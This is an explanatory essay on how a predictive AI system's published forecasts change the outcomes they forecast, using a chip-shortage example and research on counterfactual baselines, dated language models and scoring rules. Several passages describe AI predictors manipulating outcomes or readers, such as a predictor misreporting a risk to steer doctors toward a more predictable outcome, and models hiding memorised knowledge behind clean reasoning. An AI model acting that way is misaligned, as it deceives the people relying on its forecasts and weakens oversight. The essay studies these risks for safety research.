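| A forecaster that always says 10% replaces one predictor | 30% |
| The same forecaster replaces both | 25% |
| Developers hide answers independently, 1% of the time | 39.6% |
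| Developers hide answers together, 1% of the time | 20% |

The no-AI world contains no rivals, replacements or near-copies, so predicting it breaks every version of the loop. But that world differs from ours in far more than its forecasts. If each developer's chip orders account for six percentage points, removing both leaves a chance of 8%, which applies to a market that no real buyer faces. Hudson and Treutlein also don't know how to train a predictor for this world. Developers can occasionally hide an answer and compare it with what happened, but they can't observe what would happen in a world where predictors are impossible.

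"Oracle" has no clean definition, and Hudson and Treutlein expect any boundary to remove some harmless systems while leaving in some that the predictor could still influence. The boundary may matter less than it seems, because a forecaster in the imagined world creates a loop only if its output depends on the predictor's answer. This happens when it reads the answer, guesses it or closely resembles the system that gives it. Suppose an analyst's newsletter always forecasts a 20% chance of a shortage and has half as much effect on buyers as a predictor would. The newsletter raises the chance of a shortage to 25% whatever the predictor answers, so the predictor can treat it like any other fact about the market.

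A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post proposes the second repair, which is to suppose that predictors exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. A second predictor would then be no more useful than the first, so nobody would have a reason to build a replacement. The commenter also argues that such a world is closer to ours than one where predictors are impossible. Another reader objects that people who got no answer from the first machine would build one that worked. The reply is that the rule would apply to every predictor, something like a law of nature.

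That reply stops the regress, but it makes the world stranger. If people had always known they could never read a predictor, developers would not have spent years building predictors, and their chip orders would disappear as in the no-AI world. The rule keeps the market realistic only if it begins suddenly, after developers have placed their orders. Even then, it has to cover software that reads forecasts on a buyer's behalf. One clear advantage over the no-AI world is that AI systems that do other work, such as writing code, can stay and keep using chips.

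The objecting reader thinks that silencing all predictors would require a logical counterfactual, which supposes that a calculation gives a different result from its real one, such as 7 × 8 equalling 57. Such a premise could cover exact copies of the predictor, since they perform the same calculation, but it is less clear how it would apply to a rival that performs a similar one. The authors did not respond to the "never read" proposal in the thread. When another reader asked whether they had considered logical counterfactuals, one author replied that they hadn't as such, but that the idea seemed comparable to replacing a predictor with a simpler system.

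Hudson and Treutlein suggest filling the gap left by a missing predictor with a simple system that gives fixed probabilities. Such a system doesn't forecast anyone's forecasts, so there is no chain of forecasts to follow. People also have less reason to build a substitute if the simple system satisfies them. A system that gives the past frequency of shortages might satisfy them for longer than one that always gives a probability of 10%.

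Replacing only one of two predictors leaves part of the loop in place. If each predictor forecasts as if the 10% forecaster had replaced it alone, each gives 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.1 + p)/2, where p is the other's forecast, and both settle on 30%. Replacing both gives 25%. The replacement's fixed forecast also matters a great deal when buyers can panic. The chance is 20% if the replacement always forecasts 40%, and 95% if it always forecasts 50%. Hudson and Treutlein warn against letting the predictor influence how people build the replacement, since it would then regain the choice that the baseline took away.

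Coordinated hiding extends the training method of *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* to several developers. Suppose two developers each hide 1% of their answers, chosen by independent random draws. When one developer's answer is hidden, the other's is nearly always public, so both predictors learn to forecast 39.6%. Even if each developer hid half of its answers, they would learn to forecast 26.7%. With a shared draw, all the answers are hidden at once, and the predictors learn to forecast 20%, the figure for a market without forecasts. The advantage of a shared draw grows with the number of developers. With three developers each hiding 1% of their answers, independent draws would hide all the answers once in a million times, while a shared draw would do so once in a hundred.

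This is the only one of the four repairs that produces real outcomes to learn from, but those outcomes accumulate slowly. A yearly shortage question with a 1% chance of being drawn would yield, on average, one training case a century, so developers would have to train on frequent questions, such as weekly prices, and hope that what the model learns applies to rare ones. They would also have to trust one another, because a developer that secretly kept selling its forecast while every rival was silent would have the whole market to itself. Nobody can stop people who have already downloaded an open-weight model from asking it about chips.

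### Forecasting the loop instead of breaking it

A developer could also accept that a forecast affects the outcome and train the predictor to account for this. Fornasiere and colleagues would train a predictor on what happens if it outputs q, for different values of q. If there is a rival predictor, the outcome depends on both forecasts. Covering every whole percentage from 0 to 100 takes 101 questions for one predictor, 10,201 for two and more than a million for three, unless the predictor learns a simple formula that links them.

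When several forecasts are self-consistent, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing one that commits the least about the future, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would allow ties to be broken in favor of safer ones. In the panic version, either rule would favor 20%. But if a rival trained only for accuracy publishes 95%, the average of the two forecasts is 57.5%, buyers panic, and the 20% forecast is no longer correct. A publicly auditable rule therefore gives little protection against a competitor that doesn't follow it.

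Heitzig's proposed range works better with a gradual loop. Suppose one predictor reports 20% to 40% for the original shortage. Heitzig assumes that people never react more strongly or more weakly to a range than they would to the individual values in it. The resulting chance is then between 30% and 40%, so a rival that reads the range and predicts what would happen without its own forecast publishes a figure inside it. In the panic version, however, the calculation starts from the 20% chance with no forecast and stays there, so the range shrinks to 20%, which becomes false if a rival announces 95%.

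## Getting a model to describe that world, and checking it

After choosing a date, a reason for the system's absence and an assumption about substitutes, one still needs a model that can predict the resulting world. Developers normally train a model to forecast by comparing its answers with what happened. If they hide some answers at random, they can do this for the hidden-answer world, but they can never observe what happens in the never-built world.

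### What the data leave out

Ordinary records can provide part of the information needed to predict a world in which the AI system was never built. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when such records can be used to determine how much a forecast changes its own outcome, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. They ask what would happen if someone set the published forecast to a chosen value and changed nothing else.

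Recording forecasts and outcomes isn't always enough to tell what would happen without a forecast. Suppose the predictor looks only at buyers' stocks of chips. It always publishes a 60% chance of a shortage when stocks are low and 20% when they are high, and shortages follow in 60% and 20% of those cases. Perhaps buyers ignore the forecasts, and low stocks would lead to a shortage 60% of the time even without a forecast. Or perhaps low stocks alone would cause a shortage 30% of the time, and the forecast adds another 30 percentage points by making buyers stockpile. We can't tell which is true from more records of the same kind, because the same stocks always come with the same forecast.

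Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that some properties of a predictor can separate the two. If the developer adds 10 points to randomly chosen forecasts, shortages in those markets become 5 points more common if buyers react as in the formula, and no more common if they don't. Rounding also helps, because markets on either side of a rounding boundary have nearly identical stocks but noticeably different forecasts. A very complicated predictor can help too, because its forecasts vary in ways that the simpler direct effect of stocks could not produce.

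For the shortage, such records could be used to estimate the 0.5 in the formula and so recover the 20% for a market without forecasts, but not the 14% for a market without the developer's orders. The method assumes that a predictor affects the outcome only through its forecasts and leaves the starting conditions unchanged. But the developer's chip orders affected the market directly, and buyers' stocks would be different if nobody had built the system. Also, the forecasts vary from week to week, but every record since the system's launch comes from a market in which it exists. Older records describe a market without it, but those years differ from the present in many other ways.

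Developers have no outcomes from that world to train a model on, so they have to hope it generalizes from something else, such as an instruction, a set of documents or older text.

### Telling the model to set the system aside

The simplest approach is an instruction such as "Answer as though nobody had built this system." This works only if the model can set aside something it has learned, along with everything that followed from it. To measure forecasting skill on past events, researchers have tested a similar instruction that tells models to ignore everything after a certain date.

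Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tried this with GPT-4o and two other models. The models set later knowledge aside about 82.5% of the time when a question asked for it directly, such as who was president. The rate was 70% for words whose meaning had changed, and only 19.2% for events that some later event had influenced. For example, a model prompted to answer as if its cutoff were 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, as scheduled, but one that still uses its knowledge of the pandemic answers 2021.

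The question about a chip shortage in the never-built world resembles the Olympic one. It is about chips, not the predictor, but the predictor's orders and forecasts have affected everything the model has read about the recent chip market. In the same study, models trained to reason at length did better on such questions, with success rates of 70–72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48–53% for OpenAI's o3.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used a filtered set of the same questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. With a plain cutoff instruction, GPT-4o correctly answered 50.5% of the questions about indirect effects. When it first had to restate its cutoff and recall a relevant dated fact, it got 66.4% right. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead cut the figure to 25.1%,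 perhaps because thinking aloud brought up later facts. The phrase made almost no difference to another model, gpt-oss-120b.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Their best wording raised the success rate from 72% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always no, so a wording that only made the model more likely to say no would also have raised the rate.

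The answer to a never-built question is a probability, and a memory can shift it without changing a yes to a no. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested for this with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions were resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest were resolved after every model's training data ended. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with average squared errors of 0.232 and 0.243, so the models should have forecast about equally well on both if the instruction worked. The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because the models' training data included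 so much about elections and wars.

Memory most likely explains the remaining 52%. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data included events from the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's ended before then. On questions about that quarter, DeepSeek's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed most of this. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models trained specifically to reason avoided explicitly referring to later events in 98.8% of cases, yet they still had a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067). Some answers did cite later events. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes and answered 100%.

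Some evidence suggests that better models can respect such limits. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (October 2026) tested language models playing characters who can't hear or understand part of a conversation, such as a remark in Spanish. Most of the 11 open-weight models could identify what their character perceived, but still used what the character had missed in most replies. Most of the six proprietary models kept to the limit. However, ignoring one remark in a prompt is probably easier than ignoring years of training data.

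Leaving out a system is also harder than leaving out everything after a date. A model with a 2022 cutoff has to ignore everything later, while a model told that nobody built the predictor has to ignore the launch and the stockpiling it caused but still take into account a drought that cut chip production in the same month. An instruction would therefore probably work less well here than the results for dates suggest.

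### Giving the model evidence

Hubinger and colleagues argue that people can give a predictive model only observations, not facts. A developer can't make the model treat it as a fact that the founders dropped the project, but can show it a news story that reports this. The developer could therefore write documents from the world where the system was never built, perhaps a story about the founders' quarrel and a chip maker's notice of cancelled orders, and have the model continue with next year's market report.

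This assumes that the model treats the documents as genuine. It might instead treat them as fiction or a joke, or recognize them as a prompt and continue with whatever a person writing a longer prompt would add. Hubinger and colleagues suggest supplying more documents, with dates and web addresses in the same format as the training data. They also suggest that developers commit to never training on false labels, so that the model can rely on the labels.

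More documents make the intended world clearer, but each one also makes the whole set less likely, and an unlikely set of observations makes unusual explanations more plausible. Hubinger and colleagues worry about one such explanation, that a hostile, superintelligent AI already exists and can fake anything people observe.

Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to such a hidden AI, and a 0.1% chance to the documents arising honestly. If the hidden AI would certainly produce these documents, then out of 100,000 possible worlds about 1,000 contain the documents because of the hidden AI and about 100 contain them for honest reasons. A model that has seen the documents should therefore think the hidden AI about 91% likely:

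0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

| Chance of the documents arising honestly | Chance of a hidden AI, given the documents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

If the chance of a shortage is 14% in the honest world and 70% in a world where a hidden AI is secretly buying chips, the forecast comes out at 65%. A worse result than a wrong number may be an attempt to manipulate the reader, which could happen because a model that expects a hostile AI to have written the next document will try to write what that AI would have written. Manipulation is harder to fit into a single percentage than into a long description of the chip market.

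The 91% depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden AI would fake these particular documents. If the chance of that were only 1%, the probability of a hidden AI would fall to about 9%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this reduces the danger, but they point out that an AI that knew what people would ask could arrange for the evidence to match. It's hard to see why an AI would invent a quarrel between two founders, unless it wanted to hide that they had succeeded.

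The calculation also uses the model's probabilities, which its users may not share. A model trained on the founders' correspondence may assign a very low probability to a premise that seems ordinary to a chip buyer. Hubinger and colleagues would first ask the model for its probabilities, but they expect this to be harder for an alternative present than for a future event.

All of this favors dull premises, such as a failed funding round, over elaborate ones. An early divergence date also helps, because a model should assign a much lower probability to a superintelligent AI already hiding in 2019 than to one hiding now. Building the imagined world a year at a time, by feeding each description back to the model as evidence for the next, is also risky. If each description had a one in ten chance of being true, the chance of three in a row being true would be one in a thousand, before counting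 the original premise. Hubinger and colleagues recommend separate, shorter runs instead.

An intervention would avoid this calculation, but nobody can be sure that a model will treat a set of documents as one.

### Training on text from before the system

A developer could instead train a model that has never read about the system. This requires enough reliably dated text from before the project began.

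*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on web text published by then. The models rated 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. When the models had not seen the period a headline came from, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. For the newest model, whose training text covered most of those years, the figure was 0.330. Most of the predictive power therefore did not depend on hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its dated models as a conservative lower bound on how well a language model can forecast.

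These models are far weaker than the best current systems. DatedGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which is very small by today's standards. A model may also make up an answer about something missing from its training data instead of responding that it doesn't know. Yan and colleagues' 2024 model did this when asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025.

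Keeping later facts out is also difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on books, court records and other texts from 1700 to 1913. They asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events. No model gave the right year and some correct detail for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff, or some correct detail, regardless of the year, for more than 0.9%. But the best version of TypewriterLM gave both for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so a low leakage score partly reflects poor recall. The leaks, which included the Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from journals and other series that libraries had filed under the year of the first volume.

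The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. It gave complete answers for 34.5% of events before its cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model had also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove later documents. Its makers also had to train it to hold a conversation, and used Claude models to grade its answers and supply practice chats. After this training, an earlier version wrote in listicles. Modern AI therefore shaped the way talkie answers, which would be a serious flaw in a model meant to describe a world without AI.

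By default, even a perfectly clean dated model would forecast the real future from its cutoff, including the chance that somebody builds the system. The question would still need the premise that nobody did. In the earlier example, the developer builds the system in 600 of 1,000 possible histories, so that premise would have a 40% chance, and it would contradict nothing in the training text. Even if a hidden AI that would fake the evidence had a 1% chance beforehand, it would be only about 2% likely after the model accepted the premise. A more specific premise is less likely. If the premise were the founders' quarrel, with a 5% chance, the hidden AI would be about 17% likely. But specifying the quarrel also rules out the inference that slow chip progress stopped the project, so the developer has to weigh that error against the model suspecting a hidden AI.

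A dated model also lacks information about everything else that happened after its cutoff, and its picture of the world becomes less accurate over time. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. A chip forecaster with a cutoff two years ago would do much better, but it would have no information about last summer's drought.

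One compromise is to keep recent text and remove only what contradicts the premise. Hubinger and colleagues mention this but warn that the model must not simply learn to predict the filter. If the filter removes every article about the developer but leaves its orders in chip makers' accounts, a capable model may work out what is missing.

### Writing down the causes

The remaining approach is to build an explicit causal model, change the one fact and recalculate. For example, suppose every 100,000 chips the developer orders add two days to the average delivery time, and the developer ordered 300,000 in a year when the average was 159 days. Without those orders, the average would have been 153 days if all other influences had stayed the same.

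Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, showed that small neural networks can learn this kind of calculation. They generated many artificial problems in which an outcome equals some multiple of an input plus random noise. The network saw a series of examples, from which it could estimate the multiple, and then had to say what one of the outcomes would have been with a different input. To do this, it had to work out the noise in that example and apply the same noise to the new input's outcome. A network with GPT-2's design came close to the lowest possible error once it had seen enough examples.

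Miller and colleagues could train their networks because they had written the equations and knew the right answer to every imagined case. The same causal structure also applied throughout. Nobody knows the right answers for the chip market, and someone has to decide which causes to include and estimate the two days per 100,000 chips. A developer can randomize its forecasts but is unlikely to randomize its chip orders. It might get a rough estimate from orders it delayed for unrelated reasons, such as a fire at a data center.

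A causal model also goes wrong if it omits a link. If it has no link from the developer's absence to its rivals' chip orders, it gives 14% even when a rival would have bought the same chips and kept the chance at 20%. People can find that omission by reading the model's links. Fornasiere and colleagues intend to use this readability in Scientist AI, where one component proposes causal mechanisms in ordinary language and predictions have to be made using those mechanisms. They expect this to make goals harder to hide.

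For a question like the shortage, with a few measurable causes, an explicit model seems the best of these approaches, and a language model could help draft it. An explicit model is much less practical for open-ended questions, such as what scientists would have written if nobody had built the system. A dated model with an ordinary premise is probably a better choice for those.

### Checks on the answer

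A developer can test a model's predictions on the years before the system's launch, when the real world didn't contain the system and the outcomes are known. This works best with a model whose training text ends before those years, because a model that has read about them may score well from memory. Li and colleagues check for this by looking for a jump in error at the model's training cutoff. For GPT-5.1, the average squared error rose by about 0.13 at that point.

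A good score on past periods shows that the model can forecast in a world that hasn't yet had the system, but the model may still be unable to work out what a world that has the system would be like without it. To test this, a developer might compare the model's answers with estimates such as those for Stack Overflow without ChatGPT, but those estimates depend on their own assumptions.

**Related questions.** A model's answers about the same world have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 14% chance of a shortage in the never-built world, an 86.5% chance that a substitute arrives within the year, and a 40% chance of a shortage if it does. The last two figures imply at least a 34.6% chance of a shortage, so at least one of the three must be wrong. This check can't identify which one, and it can't show that consistent answers are true, because a model could consistently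 describe a world run by a hidden AI.

Ten paraphrases of one premise should produce nearly the same forecast. If they vary as widely as GPT-4o's success rates did, the forecast mostly reflects the phrasing. A real change to the premise should change the forecast, as when replacing the failed switch with the founders' quarrel lowers it from 20% to 14%. It also helps to try an irrelevant premise, such as that nobody made a certain video game, which should not change the real-world forecast. Even if all the paraphrases agree, the model may not have set its knowledge aside, since the same memory could shift every answer by the same amount.

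The model's written explanation should include who else would have built a similar system, and when. Otherwise, the forecast may rest on an unstated assumption that nobody would have. Mentioning these substitutes is weak evidence that the forecast accounts for them, because the models in Li and colleagues' experiment wrote clean reasoning while still drawing on memorized information. A better test is to tell the model that a substitute would have arrived two months later, then twelve months later, and see whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using what it wrote about substitutes. If it changes in the right direction, the model is taking the delay into account, but its own estimate of the delay could still be wrong.

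It is safer to use these checks only to reject answers than to train a model to pass them. Hudson and Treutlein warn that when nobody can verify the outcomes, training may push a model towards imagined worlds that are easier to predict but less accurate. For example, a model that described a chip market where stocks, orders and factories never change would give consistent answers under almost any wording.

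## Deciding whether the answer is useful in the real world

A prediction about a world in which the system was never built can pass all of these checks and still lead readers to a bad decision, because they live in a world where the system exists and they have read its forecast. How much this matters depends on what they are deciding and how strongly the system can affect the outcome.

### A buyer with a 25% threshold

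Suppose a company can stockpile chips for $25,000. Without the stockpile, a shortage would cost it $100,000, so stockpiling is worthwhile if the chance of a shortage is above 25%. The predictor estimates a 20% chance of a shortage in a world where it gives no answer, so the company doesn't stockpile. But other buyers have read the same answer, and their reaction raises the real chance to 30%. At that chance, not stockpiling costs the company $5,000 more on average than stockpiling would have.

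The predicted chance is 14% in a world where the AI system was never built and no rival takes the developer's place. In the real market, the developer did order its chips, so the chance starts at 20%. Publishing the 14% prediction raises it to 27%, which is also above the threshold.

| Published figure | Real chance of a shortage | Expected cost to a company that follows the figure | Expected cost to a company that can't stockpile |
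|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 14% (never-built) | 27% | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| 20% (silence) | 30% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 40% (self-consistent) | 40% | $25,000 | $40,000 |

Only one of the three published figures, 40%, leads the company to the right choice. It also makes a shortage more likely than the other two do, which hurts companies with nowhere to store chips. Both companies would be better off with no forecast, though this is partly because stockpiling is the only reaction in the example. Real chip makers also read forecasts and may respond by producing more.

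The wrong baseline harms only readers whose threshold for acting lies between the published figure and the real chance. If one is 20% and the other 30%, the error wouldn't change the decision of a company that stockpiles at 10% or one that waits for 60%.

The number of readers also matters. If only this company sees the 20%, the market doesn't react and the figure is correct. The 14% would still be six points too low, because the developer's orders affect the market whether or not anyone reads a forecast. A company can also privately correct a published 20% to the real chance of 30%. But if every buyer makes the same correction, the market reacts again, and further corrections lead to the self-consistent 40%.

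### Which questions suffer most

Publishing a prediction cannot change the answer to some questions, such as whether a theorem is true. Heitzig proves that for these questions his range shrinks to a single point, the ordinary estimate. A baseline then adds nothing, and the never-built baseline can do harm by changing the answer. The number of chips that factories made last year is a settled fact, but if the imagined world diverged from ours two years ago, its factories made a different number. The truth of a theorem is the same in both worlds, but the date when somebody proves it may differ.

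Much the same is true of near events that the system barely affects. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, give the example of a weather forecast, which helps people decide whether to take an umbrella but doesn't change the weather. Hiding the forecast wouldn't change tomorrow's rain, but removing the forecasting system from two years of history would change it a lot, because by then the imagined weather would have drifted away from the real weather. An answer about the world in which the system was never built would therefore be little more than the average chance of rain for the time of year, which is useless to someone who can see dark clouds.

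For other questions, reading the answer changes the probabilities but may leave the best choice unchanged. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the answer that would be best when the predictor outputs nothing is still best after people read it. They introduce the term for a second design, in which people always read the answer but the predictor can choose only from a short list of safe ones. Suppose a predictor is asked which of five kinds of chip is most likely to run short, and it answers memory chips. If buyers then hoard memory chips, the answer is still right, although the risk has grown. If factories switch to making memory chips, another kind may become the most likely to run short. This design works worst for questions where naming an unlikely option is enough to make it likely.

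A baseline answer can also be uninformative because nobody in the imagined world does what the question asks about. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. If researchers chose the treatment because of the predictor's earlier forecasts, there is also probably nobody testing it in a world where the predictor was never built.

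Answers from a no-AI world are least useful for long-range questions about AI and policy. Hudson and Treutlein expect such a world to be more useful for safety research than for policies on delaying AI, perhaps because readers can check some research for themselves. If researchers in the imagined world prove a theorem about safe training, the proof is also valid in the real world. They would have no AI systems to experiment on, though, so their work would be more theoretical. Nobody can check a delay policy the way they can check a proof, because the policy's success depends on which companies are building what, how fast, and who would obey.

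If the AI system had never been built, rival developers would still exist, so governments could still try to delay advanced AI. But a policy designed in that world would fit a race with one competitor missing. If that competitor leads in the real world, an estimate of how long a law would delay advanced AI could be badly wrong.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy experiment shows how far the real outcome can be from the baseline. It has 26 fictional companies, whose profits if nobody sees a forecast are the whole numbers from 0 to 25. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecasts one company at a time and learns only from cases where its forecast was hidden. When investors do read a forecast, the company earns 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6, and is forecast to earn 6, therefore earns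 7.8.

As training continues, the average squared error on hidden answers falls to zero. The error on answers that investors read does not. Armstrong and O'Rourke show it only as a curve, but their rule determines where it should settle. Once the network has learned the hidden profits perfectly, each real profit is 1.3 times the forecast, so the error is 0.3 times the hidden profit. The average of the squared errors is then

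0.09 × (0² + 1² + … + 25²)/26 ≈ 19.1

This corresponds to a typical error of about 4.4, compared with an average hidden profit of 12.5. Further training can't reduce the error, because the network already gives perfect answers to the question it was trained on.

Whether an error of this size matters again depends on the decision. An investor who wants to buy every company that will earn more than 7 would wrongly pass over the one with a forecast of 6, which will earn 7.8 once the forecast is published. If the network published all 26 forecasts at once, and each affected only its own company, every profit would rise by 30% and the ranking would stay the same, so an investor looking for the most profitable company would choose correctly. If the network published one forecast at a time, the ranking could change, because the company with a forecast of 6 would overtake a company that earns 7 without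 a published forecast.

The errors follow a simple pattern, so an investor who knows it can correct each forecast by multiplying it by 1.3. As in the chip market, this works only if the corrected forecast stays private. If the network published the corrected forecast of 7.8, the company would earn 8.88. A published forecast would match the profit only if it were 10.5.

This experiment uses the hidden-answer world, where the companies' starting position is the same as in reality. An answer that assumes the AI system was never built could also be wrong about the starting position.

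### The reader is never in the imagined world

Heitzig objects that readers already know the premise is false when they ask. He bases this objection on the view that people consult a predictor to learn something and act on it, so its influence on them is the purpose of asking. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, he argues, a baseline answer "describes the wrong world".

The objection is stronger for the never-built world, because people have read the answer and the system that gave it exists, both contrary to the premise. It doesn't apply to the umbrella example, because the rain doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

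A prediction based on a false premise can still be useful. A patient deciding whether to take a medicine needs to know what would happen without it, and knowing this is useful even if the patient then takes it. It matters whether the reader can still make the premise true. The patient can refuse the medicine and a company can decide not to stockpile, but no chip buyer can choose a world in which the predictor was never built. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer should do, though it may be what a historian of the chip market wants to know.

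### Outcomes with and without an intervention

Zezulka and Genin argue for counterfactual predictions in public services that use forecasts to decide who gets help. In one of their examples, from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh, a model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. These patients survived more often because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that admitted only patients with a high predicted risk would have sent the asthmatics home and put them in danger.

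A self-consistent forecast would not solve this. Zezulka and Genin imagine spectators who bet on patients' survival, and doctors who begin to follow those bets. If the spectators predict a low risk for asthmatics, the doctors send them home and many die. If the spectators predict a high risk, the doctors treat them intensively and most survive. To win their bets, the spectators have to predict a middling risk that leads to middling care and middling results. Their forecasts are then accurate, but the patients are worse off than they were in intensive care.

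The better approach, they argue, is to predict what would happen under each option. Write Y¹ for the outcome with treatment, Y⁰ for the outcome without it, and D for the decision, which is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. An ordinary forecast estimates

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

and so mixes the effect of the treatment with a guess about who will get it. "High risk, whatever you do" and "high risk, unless you intervene" call for different decisions, but the same number can express either. Zezulka and Genin warn that an employment office may give up on jobless workers with a high predicted risk. In Swiss data, they had found that such workers were less likely to get the most effective training, although they stood to gain most from it.

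*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) compares four ways of handling treatment when estimating a patient's risk. Only one, which estimates the risk in a world where the treatment does not exist, can inform the decision whether to start it. The other three become inaccurate once doctors treat new patients differently from the patients in the data. Yet according to *The risks of risk assessment* (2024), papers that present new prediction models seldom specify how doctors should use the predictions to choose a treatment, and reporting guidelines don't require it.

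The same approach helps with the government that releases emergency chip stocks when the published risk reaches 30%. No single published forecast can be correct there, because a forecast of 30% or more triggers the release, which cuts the risk to 5%, while a lower forecast leaves the risk at 40%. But the pair "5% if you release the stocks, 40% if you don't" stays correct whatever the government decides, provided buyers don't react to the figures themselves.

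All of these arguments support removing an intervention, which is different from removing an AI system. Suppose, with invented figures, that asthmatics with pneumonia have a 5% risk of death in intensive care and a 30% risk at home. In a world where nobody built the predictor, doctors go on treating them as they always have. If 95% of them get intensive care, the never-built answer is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 6%

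which is the misleading figure that caused the trouble. A doctor who needs the 30% has to ask what happens without intensive care.

Predicting the never-built world sometimes gives the same answer as predicting a world without the treatment. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If doctors would not give this care without a prediction, the never-built answer is also 90%. The never-built world can stand in for a world without the treatment only when the treatment depends on the predictor.

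Zezulka and Genin also assume that reporting the two outcomes doesn't change either of them. They mention possible exceptions, such as doctors who become complacent after reading that a patient should do well, or a patient who overhears a bad prediction and responds less well to treatment. They expect such effects to be small when a prediction concerns one person, and they don't consider predictions that affect a whole population. A chip forecast affects a whole population of buyers. A company that doesn't stockpile faces a 20% chance of a shortage if other buyers have seen no forecast, but a 30% chance if they have read a forecast of 20%, so the outcome without the intervention also depends on the announcement. The defence therefore works better for the government's decision than for the buyers'.

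Asking for a prediction under each option can also create a new incentive for misleading answers. In the intensive care example, a predictor trained for the best score on a single number would report exactly 70%, the highest figure that still prevents the extra care and so the closest to the 90% risk that results. If doctors ask for both figures instead, they can score only the one for the option they choose. A predictor can then get the best score by correctly reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it. The doctors withhold the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported both risks correctly.

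*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes fixing this by scoring two or more predictors on how much each one beats the others. Steering the doctors towards a more predictable outcome would then help every predictor equally, so none would gain by it. The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities, which real ones don't. In toy experiments, though, this kind of training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

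### Asking what each answer would cause

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues keep the predictor in the world and treat each answer it might release as an intervention, written do(answer = q). In the shortage example, the probability of a shortage is 30% under do(answer = 20%) and 40% under do(answer = 40%), so a company that reads the 40% answer would be right to stockpile. To help a predictor learn such effects, they suggest creating toy situations where a prediction influences an outcome and adding the results to the training data.

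Their safety check compares each candidate answer with giving no prediction, and measures the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. If the harm in question is a shortage, publishing 40% adds

ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.98

and publishing 20%, which leads to a real chance of 30%, adds about 0.54. With a limit of 0.5, the system would publish neither. This measure is stricter about rare harms: raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, more than raising one from 20% to 30%.

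The comparison works only if withholding an answer is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where withholding it is risky need a separate analysis. Ending weekly forecasts that buyers rely on might be such a case. Small effects can also accumulate. If ten releases each add 0.1 to the log-odds and the effects add up, a 20% risk becomes about 40%, even though each release is well within the limit. The design therefore has a second limit for the whole series of releases, but how to divide it among them is left for later work.

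When there isn't exactly one self-consistent answer, the auditable rules for choosing what to publish can conflict. One rule may select the answer closest to its own result, and another the answer with the lower predicted harm. In the emergency-stocks example, the closest whole percentage is 29%. If that were published, the government would keep its stocks and the real chance would be 40%, a gap of 11 points. Publishing 30% would trigger the stocks' release and cut the real chance to 5%, but the forecast would be off by 25 points. Somebody has to decide in advance which rule comes first. Writing that decision down is better than leaving it to the predictor, but it is still a decision about what should happen in the chip market.

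### Reporting a range

Heitzig would report a 20% to 40% chance of a shortage. The company's threshold for stockpiling is 25%, so the range alone doesn't settle the decision. But the 20% applies only if people get no answer. Under Heitzig's assumptions, once the market reads the range and acts on it, the real chance is between 30% and 40%, so the company should stockpile. Readers who don't know how the range was made could easily miss this. For a safety check, Heitzig suggests comparing the upper end of the range with the limit, and allowing the decision to be deferred as a third option besides releasing or withholding an answer.

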